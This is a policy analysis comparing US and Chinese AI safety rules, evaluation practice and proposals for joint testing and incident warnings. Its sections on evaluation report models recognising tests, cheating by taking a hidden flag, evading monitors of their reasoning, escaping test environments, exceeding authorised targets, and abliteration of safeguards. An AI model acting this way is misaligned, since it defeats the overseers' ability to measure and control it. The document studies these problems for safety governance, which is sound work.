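China has had compulsory national rules for longer. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), introduced the binding Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in August 2023. They apply to public services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Before release, a provider must register its model and pass a security assessment. It must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

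China's detailed requirements are in GB/T 45654-2025, an April 2025 technical standard from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but Zhang and colleagues describe two steps that a provider must complete under it before offering a model to the public. The provider first documents the training data, the rules for labelling it and a plan for monitoring the model in use. The model must then pass assessments for 31 risks, ranging from forbidden content to unreliable service. A "recommended" Chinese standard and a "voluntary" American framework may therefore both constrain companies despite being formally optional.

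The Chinese documents that deal most directly with catastrophe have less legal force. TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025 as non-binding guidance. It covers cyberattacks, loss of human control, and the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it grades risks by a system's use, scale and level of intelligence. In the same month, TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which are also non-binding. They set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and they cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. The Cybersecurity Law is binding, and an October 2025 amendment added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, but it sets no specific test for frontier models.

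The Chinese document closest to American practice is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Under this voluntary framework, a developer estimates a model's likely abilities before building it, tests the model before release and monitors it afterwards. If the results approach a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight before going further. If they cross a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, the developer may have to restrict further development or release. The suggested biology tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks.

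It is hard to tell how many Chinese companies work this way. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before release, and five more joined an updated pledge in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but has not published the results. Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published any risk evaluations.

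### Why a content test cannot stand in for a danger test

A Chinese provider and an American one could both truthfully report that a model had passed its safety tests and mean quite different things. In a content test, the assessor enters prompts and checks the answers for material the model should not produce, such as a slur or a call to overthrow the government. In a test for catastrophic risk, the assessor tries to find out how much the model could help someone who meant harm, preferably by testing it with its safeguards off. One such test compares novices working with and without the model, and another checks whether the model can break into a protected network by itself.

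A model's result on a content test reveals very little about its result on a test of dangerous capabilities, and vice versa. A model that refuses every question about growing a dangerous virus would do well in a content test on that subject. But if it also knows why a culture has failed and how to rescue it, anyone who tricks it into answering gains an expert assistant. Conversely, a model that gives a forbidden account of Chinese politics fails the Chinese assessment without putting anyone in physical danger.

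Coverage differs as well. Chinese registration applies to services for the public, so it misses models used only inside a company.

These limits follow from the purpose of the rules. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that China's early AI regulation aimed to stop the technology from disrupting existing controls on information. Regulators have since used the same tools for labelling AI-generated material and for companion chatbots, and are starting to use them for AI agents. In early 2026, after OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread rapidly through Chinese technology firms and local governments, central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. CNCERT warned of a modest but real control problem: the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or core production data.

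Chinese institutions can also test for dangerous abilities. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, reported on 15 models that write code and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional training could obtain complete attack code. The testing was research rather than a condition of release, so a developer could have done badly in it and still registered a chatbot.

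Zhang and colleagues propose that China add tests for catastrophic risk to the assessment that providers already undergo, and require each frontier developer to keep a safety policy with set thresholds. A February 2024 draft of the technical standard included an instruction for providers to watch for models that could replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but the final version lists 31 risks of a different kind. Restoring and strengthening that passage would require a new standard but not a new agency. The equivalent step would be harder in the United States, where the federal government has such tests but no law requiring developers to undergo them.

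### Five duties compared

The table compares the rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Duty | United States | China | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Voluntary CAISI tests (since 2024) and a federal hacking benchmark (2026); California requires developers to follow their published approach to assessment (law, 2026) | Compulsory assessment of content (2023); voluntary tests for biology, hacking and loss of control (2025) | In name only between the compulsory rules; real in voluntary practice |
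| Published safety plans | Law in California (2026) and, from 2027, in New York | Documents for the regulator under a recommended standard (2025); no duty to publish a plan for catastrophic risk | In name only |
| Incident reports | Law in California (24 hours for imminent danger) and, from 2027, in New York (72 hours) | Reporting duties in existing regulations; categories and severity levels in guidance (2025) | Real, though the definitions differ |
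| Security of model weights | Part of the plan that California requires (law, 2026) | General network-security duties; none specific to weights in the main AI rules | None specific to weights |
| Content rules | No counterpart for frontier models | Compulsory (2023), with detail in the 2025 standard | None |

Incident reporting is the strongest candidate for a baseline, because companies in both countries must already report incidents to a public authority. The rules overlap most on cyberattacks and least on content, since a Chinese report may concern a political post that no American law treats as an incident. An agreement could list the events that both systems recognise.

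The two countries' published plans differ more than they appear to. Chinese providers prepare plans for handling security emergencies and monitoring their services, but these plans are mainly for the regulator and need not mention weapons or loss of control. Few companies have voluntarily published plans that cover those risks, and even the three Chinese firms that promised safety frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit had not published them by the end of 2025.

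A duty to protect model weights may be hard to add because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. The duty would matter only before release and for models that stay private. Content rules are best left out of an agreement, because much of what China requires on content conflicts with American free-speech law.

Testing is the most promising area. Sheehan observes that research on frontier safety has deeper roots in the United States, while Chinese officials have years of experience running mandatory registration and testing without dramatically slowing innovation. He proposes that the two countries learn from each other and improve their own safeguards in parallel. This would not require identical rules, but it would let either government drop a test at any time, which an agreed baseline would not.

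It is less clear which danger the two governments should start with. On paper, they overlap most on hacking, which is the American order's only subject and is covered by Chinese law, guidance and research. But each government is suspicious of the other's hackers. The Asia Society's briefing on the institutions behind the dialogue, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, calls cyber particularly sensitive, given Chinese operations against American infrastructure and American complaints of stolen technology. It suggests that nuclear, biological and similar weapons may be easier to start with, because neither government wants knowledge of them to reach third parties. That seems right for a first exchange of test methods, even though neither country requires a biology test.

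### Authority and testing skill sit in different agencies

Both governments also have to carry out whatever their leaders agree, and the Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in each. The people who know most about testing models have little power over developers, while the agencies that do have it mostly lack specialists who can evaluate a frontier model.

CAISI is the clearest American case, with the largest pool of testing expertise in the federal government but no power to hold back a release. The June order does not name CAISI. The order requires consultation with the Commerce Department through the head of NIST, but the NSA director decides which models it covers. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but an intelligence agency is an odd partner for a first technical exchange with China. The Department of Energy also has expertise, and its National Nuclear Security Administration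 has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The White House forced out Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he took over, because he had worked for Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall succeeded him and resigned in July after about three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily in charge. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News). Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's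 budget.

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre influence and money. Both could be right. Closer ties would narrow the gap between expertise and authority in Washington, but would also give Chinese officials more reason to doubt a favourable result for an American model.

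Trump created another coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, after the Asia Society had published its analysis. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. This puts the head of American intelligence in the same group as Bessent, who has handled the talks with China. Trump announced mostly outreach to groups such as consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The same agencies as before still do the testing.

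In China, the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, but it specializes in information control and data security. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment in computing. Two security ministries deal with cybercrime and intelligence, and the armed forces have their own channels. The foreign ministry represents China in talks on AI but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct any of these bodies.

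CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions that was made public in February 2025. American readers sometimes mistake it for a Chinese CAISI, but it does not test models itself. Several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make its participation awkward. None of these members can negotiate for the state. CnAISDA seems to have good relations with leading Chinese developers, but its evaluators have not worked inside companies as closely as CAISI's have.

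### Who would sign, test and answer

Trump and Xi could approve a short text themselves. Otherwise, the most likely American signatory is Bessent, whose department has few staff working on AI and little experience with it. His natural counterpart is Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's trade negotiations with the United States. China's foreign ministry could also sign, as it led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024, but the CAC and the security ministries would give its signature little weight without visible support from Xi. No American official's signature would by itself oblige a company to undergo testing.

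The choice of testers would depend on the danger. For biology, the best match is probably CAISI, a government office, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit institute. For hacking, the NSA would have to work with some part of the Chinese security system, and both would be reluctant to share their methods. The Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members and give them real powers. Until that happens, the Chinese testers could compare methods with Americans but could not make a Chinese company submit a model.

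Even a simple query would involve several parties. Suppose Beijing asked whether an American developer had tested a new model for biological risk before release. The question would go to the Treasury or the State Department, and CAISI might have the answer. But CAISI would have obtained it through a voluntary agreement, so officials would probably want the company's consent before telling a rival government anything. If the question concerned hacking, the benchmark would be classified, and even a yes or no might hint at which abilities American intelligence considers dangerous.

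If Washington asked whether a Chinese model could replicate itself, China's foreign ministry would presumably turn to the CAC. The CAC's registration file on the model would cover training data, content and monitoring, but need not mention self-replication. The CAC would then have to ask the developer, which might have tested for it privately, as DeepSeek reportedly has, or might never have considered it.

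The Asia Society suggests that this kind of fragmentation may be a more immediate constraint on cooperation than mistrust. Its main precedent is the Geneva channel, which it says ended mainly because the delegations were made up of generalists without technical capacity or authority over frontier models. The change of American president seems at least as good an explanation. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, only ten days after the June order, also suggests that divided authority does not stop Washington when the White House has decided to act. Fragmentation is more of an obstacle to routine work that presidents will not supervise, such as answering the same technical question about every new model.

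An agreement could deal with part of this by naming one office on each side that is allowed to collect answers from whichever agency or company has them. The Super Intelligence Force could take that role in Washington if it gained technical staff. In Beijing, the office would need backing from the party leadership. The CAC sits below a party commission whose members include Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and a ministry or developer would find it hard to ignore a request he supported.

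## Testing and safeguards before a model is released

The two governments would have to agree on what to ask each other, even if each had an office to answer technical questions. Just before the Beijing summit, Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that they start with how to test models for extreme risks. He compares this to crash-testing cars before sale, but notes that the comparison is imperfect because developers update models after release and users discover new abilities in them. He thinks the conversation has become easier since the Geneva talks because China now invests more in AI safety. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's.

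The table gives an illustrative wording for a testing clause and for three others that would have to go with it.

| Clause | Draft duty | Danger | What a government would share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before anyone outside the development team uses a covered model, its developer shall test it, with safeguards off, for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattack and for loss of human control. | A developer releases a dangerous ability without knowing about it | The kinds of test, the dates, the model version, and whether it crossed each threshold |
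| Safeguards | If a model crosses a threshold, its developer shall not release it until expert attackers have failed, for an agreed number of hours, to get past its safeguards. | Criminals or terrorists use an ability the developer knows about | Which threshold the model crossed, the type of safeguard, and the result of the attack |
| Weight security | From the end of training, a developer shall keep a covered model's unpublished weights on systems that have withstood an independent break-in test in the past year. | A thief runs the model with no safeguards | The date and result of the break-in test, but not the layout of the defences |
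| Open weights | A developer shall not publish a model's weights if the model still crosses a threshold after testers have stripped out its safeguards and tried to retrain it. | A dangerous release that nobody can reverse | The result for the altered model and the planned release date, some weeks ahead |

Some supporters of the dialogue would reject all four. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want experts to exchange testing protocols without negotiating anything, and oppose even shared norms as a goal. Under their plan, the governments could still share much of the information in the last column, but no developer would have to act on it. They may be right to start with exchanges, since officials who have never compared test results can hardly negotiate a threshold.

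### How an evaluation works

One of the simpler examples is the American test of how well OpenAI's o1 model could hack, from December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes at the time, described the procedure, which went roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI gave the evaluators an early version of the model for a limited period before release. It did not yet have all the safeguards planned for the public version.
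2. The evaluators took 40 puzzles from public hacking competitions, a collection called Cybench. To solve one, the model has to find a hidden string of characters, the "flag", usually by exploiting a flaw in a piece of software.
3. They connected the model to a sealed-off virtual computer. The model reads the task and proposes a command, software runs the command and returns the output, and the model proposes another. An attempt ends when the model submits the flag or after 100 messages.
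4. They ran trial versions, read the results and fixed whatever was holding the model back. Because o1 had trouble formatting its commands, they added a way for it to recover from errors.
5. The model made ten attempts at every puzzle. Specialists from the institute, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency then read the transcripts.

The o1 model solved 45% of the puzzles at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models the institute tested. But its average success rate on a single attempt was only 35%. A threshold of 40% would therefore catch o1 on the first measure and clear it on the second. The difference between the two measures can be much larger. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is

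1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 0.65

The first measure is usually more relevant to hacking, because a criminal who can see whether an attack has worked may keep trying. It is less relevant to biological weapons, where one failed attempt could waste months of work.

The score is also imprecise because the test has only 40 tasks. The standard error of a 45% score (roughly, how far it would shift with a different set of similar tasks) is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 8 percentage points. The model's ten-point lead amounts to four tasks. An agreement that set its threshold as a percentage would need many more tasks, or a rule for results close to the threshold.

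A high score is good evidence that a model can do at least the tasks it solved, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it is safe. The institutes acknowledged that real users would probably find techniques their testers had missed, and they spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. Models also lose points by refusing questions they could answer. To correct for this, OpenAI counts some refusals as successes, according to its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. This gives an upper bound on the model's ability, which is cautious but can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

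Tests also go out of date. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also built a version of the test using flaws from the previous three months, because the model might have seen the original ones in training (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Even if it had not seen them, a test on which a model scores 100% cannot show whether its successor is more capable.

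Biology tests measure the danger less directly. In 2024 the American institute gave Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a set of practical research tasks that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework also suggests. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that, with software tools, the model slightly outperformed human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It did much worse than the experts at planning cloning experiments and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The questions did not test knowledge of weapons, and choosing the right answer from a list is easier than getting an experiment to work. The American institute suggested that studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help would be more informative, but these take longer and cost more.

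### Models that recognise a test

Tests for loss of control can also mislead because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The visible form of this is "metagaming", which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines as reasoning, in the model's written chain of thought, about how it will be graded or rewarded.

In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and hid a second flag in the testing software, which a model could take to cheat. GPT-6 Astra never tried to cheat, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the time. A critique on LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs and so had probably recognised that it was being tested.

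The objection weakens the result but does not invalidate it. Suppose a model gets through 100 such runs without cheating. By a standard rule of thumb, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of cheating is below about 3/100, or 3%. If half of the runs contain signs that the model recognised the test, and only the other 50 count, the limit rises to 3/50, or 6%. Even those 50 runs may be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

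The problem seems to be getting worse. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in a review that month, recorded more signs that the model had detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Such evasion is a particular concern for an agreement because evaluators rely on the same written reasoning to notice when a model has detected a test.

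A model can also look worse than it is when it recognizes that it is being tested. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that agreed to create a fake identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. The agent remarked that this was a simulation and that people should use such exercises responsibly. Nobody can tell from that run whether the agent would have refused a real request.

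Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. An agreement could require developers to run loss-of-control tests and report how many runs contained signs that the model recognized it was being tested, without treating a test that finds no failures as permission to release the model.

Sheehan considers such models a good subject for technical exchanges between the United States and China, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He also wants the two sides to discuss how to build test environments that contain a model. Developers in both countries have had failures of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its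 test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, which drew scrutiny in August. OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. A testing clause should therefore also cover the safety of the tests.

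### The joint American and British tests

The United States and Britain have already tested unreleased models together, although they are close allies. In a memorandum of understanding signed on 1 April 2024, they agreed that their AI safety institutes would work towards a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and explore staff exchanges. Within months the institutes had gone further and tested two models before release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then o1.

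Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then worked together on methods and interpreting the results. They gave the developers their initial findings before release. To test hacking ability, the British institute used 47 tasks, 32 of them private, which experts graded by the skill required. The American institute used the public Cybench puzzles. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

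| Model | Evaluator and tasks | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | British, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | British, apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | American, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% |
| o1 | British, technical non-expert level | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | British, apprentice level | 46% | 46% |
| o1 | American, Cybench | 45% | 35% |

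The two institutes got different results for both models. o1 was well ahead of the other models on the American puzzles, but on the British tasks it was behind at the lower level and tied at the higher one. The institutes may both have tested correctly, because they used different tasks and only a few of them. But if an agreement had required extra safeguards for any model better at hacking than its predecessors, the United States would have applied the rule to o1 and Britain would not have.

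The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the joint report omits them. Both reports warn against taking the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. The institutes had agreed on how to work together but had not set a passing score for models.

Since then both institutes have changed their names, the American one to CAISI and the British one to the AI Security Institute, and their tests have become much harder. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, after Moonshot launched it as an online service but before the planned release of its weights. The main test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American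 models 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two strongest models. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

The K3 assessment is closer to the Chinese-American case than the 2024 tests were. It shows that a government can test a rival's model as soon as the public can use it, but the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the evaluators to a small selection of tests. For the American closed models, the evaluators had versions with the safeguards switched off. A testing clause would mainly give evaluators, or at least each country's own, earlier access and versions of the model better suited to testing.

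### What the international network found

More governments have tested models together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in November 2024 and does not include China. In its pilot exercise, American, British and Singaporean evaluators tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same school mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). If a safety standard had flagged models that scored 90% or more, the American and British tests would have flagged this model, but the Singaporean test would not.

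The evaluators found out why their scores differed only after they had shared their code and the model's full output. Their software differed in how it picked out the final answer and in how much text it let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%. Scores on a reading test also differed, at 73.3%, 77.5% and 82.7%, but this difference was harder to correct. The Americans had the highest score because they had spent more time improving the instructions they gave the model. This was not an error, so an agreement would have to specify how much effort evaluators should put into improving a model's score.

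The second exercise, in February 2025, tested two models in ten languages. Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, says the main lessons were that scoring is subjective, translation is imperfect and automatic evaluation has limits.

In the third exercise, which Seah and colleagues describe, evaluators tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of private information and hacking. In the fraud and leak tests, they had two AI models judge whether an agent had behaved safely and compared the verdicts with those of human reviewers. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the humans in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The models were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the humans. If the United States and China let AI models grade their tests, the language alone could shift the results.

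In the hacking tests, a keyword search found signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of these problems may have made the models look less capable than they were.

The United States is not listed as a participant in the third exercise, although the evaluators used an American adaptation of Cybench. UK AISI (2026) still lists it among the network's ten members. At a meeting hosted by CAISI in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By July 2026 the network had a common guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Chinese evaluators can use the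 published guide without joining the network, though they had no say in writing it.

### Sharing a test without its questions

The usual objection to joint testing is that it reveals too much sensitive information. A reader can learn where to concentrate from a test question about which step in growing a pathogen most often fails. A hacking task might rely on a software flaw that an intelligence agency has kept secret. A rival government could also learn from detailed results how strong a company's next model is.

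Governments can share how they test models without revealing the test questions. They could tell each other which dangers they test for, how many attempts a model gets, whether its safeguards are turned off, how they score the answers and what score requires action. Singer proposes similar limits. He would not let either side explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wants American companies to help their government decide what is safe to discuss. Some tests, including LAB-Bench and Cybench, are already public, so there is little left to hide about them.

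This reply works less well when the result depends on details of how the test is run. In the network's pilot, evaluators following broadly the same procedure got scores 6.5 points apart, and had to exchange the model's full output to find out why. On a biology test, that output would include answers to dangerous questions. Putting more or less effort into the instructions changed the reading score by more than nine points, and Singer would keep such instructions secret for hacking or biology tests. So the information needed to compare two results is often what each government has most reason to withhold.

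Keeping test questions secret also hides how difficult the test is. A government could follow the agreed procedure exactly but choose questions so hard that none of its own models ever crossed the threshold. Both governments could partly fix this by running their secret tests on the same open-weight model and exchanging only the scores. If the model solved 60% of the American tasks and 20% of the Chinese ones, the Chinese test would be harder and would need a lower threshold.

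CAISI and its British counterpart already use statistics of this kind to put models on one scale, even when the models have taken different tests. A gain of 400 points on that scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. Two governments could place their secret tests on a common scale by using several open models as reference points. The method is weakest for the best closed models, because they are stronger than any open model available for comparison.

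Disclosing a test's threshold can reveal as much as disclosing its questions, as in the earlier example of the classified American benchmark. For hacking, public tests are probably good enough for a start. For biology, governments might be able to share only the general kind of test and a yes-or-no result, which would give the other side little reason for confidence unless it already trusted the testers. How each government could check that the tests took place is a separate problem.

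### Safeguards and stolen weights

GPT-6 Astra illustrates how a safeguards clause might work. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company therefore strengthened its protections against harmful hacking before releasing the model. The draft clause likewise allows the release of a dangerous model if its safeguards hold.

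Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into the simulated network, which shows why somebody has to test safeguards. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so the clause would have applied to it if the threshold were a single success, but not if it were success in half of all attempts.

The safeguards also have to hold after release, which is harder. If 120,000 users each spend one minute trying to trick the model, they spend 2,000 hours in total, as much as 20 experts who each attack it for 100 hours. The clause should therefore also require the developer to watch for successful attacks and fix the weaknesses they exploit, which is possible while the model runs on the developer's own computers.

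A thief who steals a model's weights can remove these safeguards. Because the weights are large, one defence is to limit how much data a developer's secure servers can send out each day. Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 280 days to copy a model of that size over the network, and staff would have time to notice. An independent break-in test could check whether the limit works without either government having to describe its developers' other defences.

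Weight security is an awkward subject for these two governments because each suspects that the other's intelligence services are the most likely to steal its model weights. They could still agree to protect weights against criminals, but neither would reveal enough to make theft easier. A clause on weight security also would not prevent distillation, which requires only a model's answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

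### Kimi K3.1 Pro and open weights

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Before the release, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. It said it wanted to avoid open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

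To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts, on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |
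| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). This is probably because hacking and ordinary programming overlap. Much of an attacker's work is finding flaws, which a model also has to do to repair them.

An agreement could have allowed or blocked the release, depending on how it set the threshold. A fixed limit of 50% would have blocked both versions of K3.1 Pro. A rule against exceeding the best existing open model would have blocked the version without the cuts and allowed the released one, because DeepSeek's score lies between theirs. Moonshot's stated aim is close to this second rule, which a developer can follow without falling behind its open competitors. But the limit rises with every release that breaks it or comes from a country outside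 the agreement.

Removing dangerous material is still a better safeguard for open weights than training a model to refuse. Tech Against Terrorism tested open models that people had altered to stop refusing, a technique known as abliteration, and found an "almost complete absence of guardrails", according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point. Restoring a missing skill is harder than removing refusals, but someone with hacking material and enough computing power could try to teach the model that skill again. The draft clause therefore requires testers to try retraining the model first, and only the score after that attempt should count.

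Evaluators also need time to test a model before its developer publishes the weights. CAISI finished assessing another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July 2026, 22 days after its developer had published the weights (CAISI, 2026), so no finding could have led to a recall. For K3 and K3.1 Pro, Moonshot scheduled the release of the weights for 11 or 12 days after launching the service. That was enough time for the joint assessment of K3 but probably not for retraining tests. A fixed interval of a month or more between launch and the release of the weights would let evaluators finish while the developer could still withhold them.

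MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep restrictions on open models out of the talks. Almost all Chinese models are open, so they expect Beijing to see such pressure as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. They also note that American policy encourages open models. Their argument is strong against a general ban but weaker against a condition that applies only to models above a danger threshold, especially since China has its own concerns about hacking tools. In October its government proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws. But AsiaOne reported that month that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, so the rules would not settle how to treat open models.

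The clause on open weights would burden Chinese developers more than American ones, while the opposite is probably true of weight security. Negotiators might therefore find the two easier to accept together. There is also a practical reason to combine them. Without the clause, safeguards on closed models would keep a dangerous ability from criminals only until open models caught up. The British institute estimated in 2026 that open models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

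## Warning the other side of an AI incident

Tests before release will miss some faults, and several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during these tests. An incident notification is a warning from one government to the other about a serious event involving an AI model. The channel for such warnings is the most concrete thing Washington and Beijing have agreed to build.

The main use of a warning would be to keep the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American model escaped from a test and entered the computers of a Chinese port, Chinese engineers might trace the intrusion to an American address, but they could not tell whether anyone in Washington had ordered it. Xiao warned of this mistake in May, and Tsinghua CISS, the centre where she and Sun work, thinks it would be easy to make between rivals who already distrust each other. *Can the United States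 and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) adds that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, which may include cyberattacks.

### What Bessent proposed

On 20 September 2026, after talks with He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented it as a channel for communication rather than a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI but not the proposal.

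Six days later both governments listed a channel among the results of Xi's visit to Washington. Yet on 3 October Bessent said he still planned to propose the notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Most likely, the leaders had approved a channel in principle and left the procedure for later. Bessent thought the Chinese had become more interested after realising how powerful their own open models were. He cited an incident in which Kimi, Moonshot's model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

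Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases him more closely, as saying that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models".

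This version uses "serious" in place of the September proposal's reference to national security, and the warning now seems to concern the sender's own models. The second change would leave a gap for open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country altered a copy of Kimi and attacked American hospitals with it, Beijing could reasonably say that the copy was no longer a Chinese model. The paraphrase also describes the warning as optional.

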